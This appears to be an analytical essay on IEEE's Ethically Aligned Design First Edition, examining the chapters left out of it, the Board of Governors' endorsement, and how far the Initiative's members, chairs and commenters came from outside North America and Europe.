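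Three chapters did not appear: Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems, Extended Reality, and Safety and Beneficence of AGI and Artificial Superintelligence. The Initiative cited "timing reasons" and said the committees' work was ongoing. Once IEEE accepted the chapters, they could appear in EAD or another IEEE publication.

Timing is a plausible explanation for Extended Reality, which joined EAD only in version 2. It is less convincing as a full explanation for the other two, which had been in EAD since 2016 and had gone through both rounds of public comment. The chapters on well-being, policy, classical ethics and affective computing were a year newer, yet they were ready in time. The committees for the two older chapters may have worked more slowly, but the review criteria suggest other possibilities.

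The weapons chapter would have tested IEEE's neutrality. In version 1, the weapons committee recommended that technical organizations accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society, and it complained of "significant loopholes" in professional organizations' codes of conduct. IEEE is both kinds of organization, so it would have been publishing recommendations and criticism that applied to itself, on a subject that divides governments.

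With AGI, the doubt may have been about maturity. Version 1 states plainly that unintended behavior becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. The overview of version 2 attributes a similar warning to "some theories" and refers to "alleged" AGI in the section's title. Someone who edited the text had evidently become wary of the subject by 2017.

None of this proves that IEEE held back either chapter because of its content. Version 2 had grouped the three missing subjects with affective computing under the heading "Future Technology Concerns", and affective computing passed the review, so the reviewers did not reject everything that seemed speculative. But "timing" could equally mean a late draft, an unresolved dispute or an institutional objection. IEEE could have removed the suspicion with one sentence on each chapter stating which criterion it had yet to meet.

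The 2017 drafts of the weapons and AGI chapters seem to be the latest public versions. IEEE SA continued its work on extended reality through the sister initiative that led to P7030, although it is unclear whether that group used the unfinished chapter.

### What the Board of Governors endorsed

The First Edition reprints a resolution by the Board of Governors, the highest governing body of the IEEE Standards Association. In it, the Board thanks the Initiative's leaders and members for creating the First Edition and "supports and commends the collaborative process" by which they achieved "extraordinary consensus" in less than three years. The Board also "endorses and offers" the First Edition to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance" in the ethical development of A/IS.

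The Board therefore endorsed the document itself as well as the process. But the resolution describes the Initiative as still "in the process of final editing and publishing" the First Edition, so the Board endorsed the text before it was final and cannot have been approving each recommendation as printed.

The First Edition summarizes the resolution in two other places. In one summary, the Board endorses "the work of the IEEE Global Initiative". The other, printed just below the disclaimers, omits the word "endorses" and describes the Board as commending the process and offering the work for consideration.

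The disclaimer that EAD does not necessarily reflect IEEE's position is compatible with the resolution, though barely. The Board governs the Standards Association, which is only one part of IEEE, and it recommended the text as guidance without making it IEEE-wide policy.

ARTICLE 19 was already confused about EAD's status in 2018, when its comments on version 2 described EAD as not yet an official IEEE document and asked to be notified if that changed. Despite the promise to post comments as received, the Standards Association added an editorial note to the submission. IEEE explained there that EAD was "in fact an official IEEE document", because an approved program had produced it, but was not an approved position statement of IEEE as a whole.

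After the resolution, EAD was an official IEEE document that the Standards Association's Board of Governors had endorsed, but IEEE had not adopted it as its position. Anyone who quotes EAD as evidence of IEEE's views should at least name the Board, since its resolution is the only institutional endorsement that the First Edition reports.

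## How far participation reached beyond North America and Europe

Readers of version 1 complained that it was "fairly 'Western'" in cultural orientation. IEEE accepted the criticism in December 2017 and explained that the first 100 or so members had come largely from North America and the European Union.

Before anyone commented, the Initiative's committee on economics and humanitarian issues had already observed in version 1 that many debates about A/IS took place among well-off people in advanced countries. The committee listed the Initiative's own membership as an "issue" and recommended that every committee include people from developing countries. But it set no number or deadline, and nobody in the Initiative had to act on the recommendation because it was only a candidate.

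In the counts below, the West means the United States, Canada, the European Union (which then included the UK), Norway, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. Australia is included, although it is in neither North America nor Europe, because recruiting Australians would do little to make a text less Western. Mexico, Israel, Japan and Russia count as outside the West.

### Where the first members worked

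Of the 108 people on the eight committees that wrote version 1, only two clearly worked for institutions outside the West. Edson Prestes was a professor at a federal university in Brazil, and Hruy Tsegaye was a founder of iCog Labs, an AI company in Ethiopia. A few others had looser ties, such as Raj Madhavan, who ran a company in Maryland but was also a visiting professor in India.

The four committees that had not yet published a section included four more people, from South Africa, Thailand, Hong Kong and Mexico, all on the Classical Ethics Committee. That makes six people out of 146, or about 4%.

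Only four of the twelve committees had a member who clearly worked in a developing country, and Prestes was that member on two of them. The Personal Data Committee appears to have had none, although version 1 used sub-Saharan Africa to show why personal data would matter more in poorer countries. It cited a forecast that mobile internet subscribers there would rise from 17% of the population in 2013 to 37% by 2020.

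### What the remedies could achieve

When IEEE released version 2, it listed several remedies, the most direct of which was recruitment. It reported new members from China, Korea, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, but gave no number for any country. The 2016 lists already included members from China, Brazil, Mexico and Thailand.

Other lists from 2017 differ. The IEEE Global Initiative said it had new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. Earlier that year, Newman listed the US, the EU, Australia, India, China, Korea and Japan as the homes of more than 200 experts. Newman's list omitted Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa, so a country missing from such a list may still have had members.

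Seven of the ten countries named in the two lists of new members are in Asia, and none is African or Arab. Africa had two members in 2016, and in version 2 IEEE thanked the African Centre of Excellence for Information Ethics, where one of them worked. But the Initiative did not report adding anyone from the continent in response to the criticism.

The Initiative also helped members translate the executive summary of version 1 into several languages. This was an easy way to reach new readers, but it was less useful for getting comments. The summary listed the issues but left out most of the candidate recommendations in the full text, so people who could read only the translation would have had few proposals to comment on.

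IEEE also listed the "new" Classical Ethics Committee among the changes made since version 1, but the Initiative had set it up before receiving the criticism. When version 1 appeared, the committee already had 15 members, and one of its subcommittees was studying cultural bias. It had written of an "urgent need" to go beyond Western ethics and include traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism. The committee was still a sensible way to address the criticism, and with four members from outside the West it was the most international of the twelve committees.

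The remedies also included two reports. *Becoming a Leader in Global Ethics*, by the glossary's chair, Sara Mattingly-Jordan, covered reader feedback. The committees could learn from it what they had missed, but she worked at Virginia Tech, so her report could not by itself add people from other regions. For the second report, the Initiative asked its newer international members to describe the state of A/IS ethics where they lived. This made good use of their local knowledge but put it in a separate document, which the committees would have had to read and use to revise their own chapters. The First Edition's list of works that the Initiative inspired includes the glossary and a set of online courses but neither report.

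The Initiative held workshops in Mumbai, Japan and China, according to Newman. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, hosts a copy of version 1's summary that IEEE appears to have prepared for an "AI in Asia" event. Workshops can reach people who would never have answered a call for comments in English. But participants help write the text only if they then join a committee, and the Initiative does not seem to have reported how many did.

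IEEE gave the Outreach Committee a task broader than geography, asking it to find work on A/IS ethics by women, people of color, students and other groups. One of its partners was AI4ALL, an American non-profit that later commented on version 2. A committee could find such work without recruiting anyone from outside the United States.

By 2019 the initiative also had a Global Coordination Committee. Its three chairs all came from outside the West, but the committee had no chapter of its own to write. Victoria Wang headed the China IP Group and had been on the Drafting Committee since 2016. Arisa Ema worked at the University of Tokyo, and Pavel Gotovtsev at the Kurchatov Institute, a research center in Moscow.

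### Who led the Initiative by 2019

The First Edition names its leaders but not their institutions, so the 2019 figures below are based on where each person is known to have worked at about that time. The 2016 figures use the first institution listed for each member.

| Group | Total | Clearly from outside the West |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the eight committees that wrote version 1, 2016 | 108 people | 2 |
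| Members of all twelve content committees, 2016 | 146 people | 6 |
| Executive committee, including officers, 2019 | 17 people | 3 |
| Chairs of the thirteen content committees, 2019 | 22 people | 0 |
| Comments on version 2, 2018 | 73 entries | 5 |

The three on the executive committee were Danit Gal in Japan, Malavika Jayaram in Hong Kong and Hagit Messer Yaron in Israel. About half of the seventeen worked in the United States, and the rest were in Europe, Canada or Australia. This was some progress from 2016, when the executive committee had fifteen people and only Yu Yuan, the founder of a think tank that served clients in China, did his main work outside the West.

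The content committees did not make the same progress. In 2019, about two-thirds of their chairs worked in the United States and none worked outside the West. Madhavan, who had a visiting post in India, was the closest to an exception in 2017, but he was no longer a chair by 2019. Gal and Jayaram, who chaired supporting committees in 2017, had also given up those posts by then.

The Initiative mostly gave people from outside the West advisory and coordinating roles, but a content committee's chairs had more say over its chapter than members of the executive committee did.

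It could have changed this without asking anyone to step down, by adding a second chair from Africa, Asia or Latin America to each of the three content committees that had only one in 2019. Most committees already had two chairs. The three included Sustainable Development and Classical Ethics, where knowledge of other regions was most obviously useful.

### Who commented on version 2

The contents list of IEEE's collected feedback has 73 entries. Sixteen are from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia, 78 students in all. Several groups describe themselves as fourth-year students, so the submissions were probably a class assignment.

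Only five entries clearly come from outside the West. Pradyot Sahu, the director of an Indian company, sent two, and the others came from a research institute in Brazil, the Kurchatov Institute in Russia and an engineering college in Israel. Many entries give no country, so the real number may be higher. Even so, one American university sent more than three times as many comments as these four countries combined.

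The students were entitled to comment, and there is no reason to think their comments were worse than others'. But an open call reaches people who already know about the project, read English easily and have time to respond. A professor in Virginia can assign EAD to a class, while an official or engineer in Nairobi may never hear of it. To hear from the missing regions, the Initiative would have needed to ask particular organizations there for comments, and perhaps to accept comments in languages other than English.

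Emil Vlad, an engineer who commented on the document, objected to the phrase "evergreen in nature" and wanted a literal expression instead, because English was not the first language of many IEEE members and even more of the document's users. This is a small point, but plain wording throughout the document would have helped readers who were not native English speakers and taken almost no effort.

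*Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI*, a 2019 article in IEEE's own magazine, The Institute, claimed that thousands of experts around the world had given feedback over three years. The list of those who sent written comments on version 2 has only about 140 people and organizations, more than half of them the Virginia students. The thousands could also include people who commented on version 1, workshop audiences and committee members.

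### Whether other traditions changed the text

The introduction drew on more ethical traditions with each version. In version 1, it opened with *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's idea of human flourishing, and mentioned no other tradition. Version 2 added Shinto, Confucianism and Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition centered on community, and the First Edition added the School of Mo, an ancient Chinese school of philosophy. Yet the First Edition's introduction states that "ultimately, our goal should be eudaimonia", so the goal still comes from Aristotle and the other traditions serve as examples.

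The eight general principles start from internationally recognized human rights and do not mention any ethical tradition. A good argument for this is that governments in every region have signed human rights treaties, so the Initiative could appeal to something they had already accepted instead of choosing between, for example, Kantian and Confucian ethics. A long list of traditions might also have given developers little guidance.

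But human rights do not settle every question on which traditions might differ. Under the principle on data agency, for example, developers should help individuals access and share their data and keep control over their identity. The principle, as worded, deals only with individuals, but someone who starts from Ubuntu might ask when a family or community should also have a say.

The First Edition of EAD presents classical ethics as a foundation and gives it its own chapter. The chapter's summary describes a study of more than 2,500 years of ethical traditions but does not link any of them to a particular recommendation. The other chapters' summaries do not name any non-Western tradition. Non-Western traditions therefore seem to have influenced how the Initiative introduced EAD more than what it recommended, although individual chapters may contain exceptions.

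More than one chapter dealt with cultural difference. The Embedding Values Committee had argued since 2016 that the values built into a machine are largely specific to its users and tasks. In the First Edition, it advises developers to start by identifying the norms of the community where a system will operate. A developer in any country could use this advice, but would have to find out what the local norms are, and the committee did not need to know them to give it.

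Where members worked may have affected the content of the longest chapter, on law. In 2016, 14 of the Law Committee's 17 members worked in the United States and the other three in Britain or Switzerland. The committee had new chairs by 2019 and may have had a wider membership, but the First Edition's notes on the legal status of machines draw only on Western sources, citing American law journals, a proposal in Estonia and a resolution of the European Parliament.

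### The claim of "six continents"

In 2017, IEEE said the Initiative had participants from six continents and, elsewhere in the same document, experts from "all but one continent". Calvo and Peters repeated the claim to a wider public in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*, and it also appears in the First Edition.

The claim is probably true, but it shows very little, because one person on each continent would be enough to make it true. The Initiative's 2016 lists already included Prestes in South America, two members in Africa (Tsegaye and a colleague in South Africa), and others in Thailand, Hong Kong and Australia. The claim would therefore have been true even of the membership that IEEE called largely North American and European. A count of members by country would have been more informative, and the Initiative could have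 made one from the affiliations it had already collected.

Critics made the same complaint about AI ethics groups in general. Currier (2020) quoted a warning that without wider geographic representation, such groups would produce a "global vision" that reflected only a few regions, mainly North America and northwestern Europe. The critics thought the groups were well-intentioned and supported their effort to agree on international definitions, but objected to calling the result global.

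The Initiative could partly answer this criticism. It had admitted the problem three years earlier, had recruited in at least nine countries and was "eager for new voices and perspectives". Anyone could also join the P7000 working groups, although IEEE did not break down their membership by country either. But the criticism still applied to the people who led the writing, since all the content committees' chairs in 2019 came from the West.

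The Initiative's work inspired the IEEE Standards Association to help set up the Open Community for Ethics in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (OCEANIS), a forum for organizations interested in standards. OCEANIS had a somewhat better regional balance than the Initiative. Converge Digest listed nine founding members besides the association, including the national standards bodies of Ecuador and Turkey and a Chinese institute for electronics standards. Member organizations can send staff to represent them, whereas the Initiative depended on individuals who had heard of it and were able to volunteer. Inviting institutions is therefore a promising way to widen participation, but only in the places where they are invited, and OCEANIS had no founding member from Africa.
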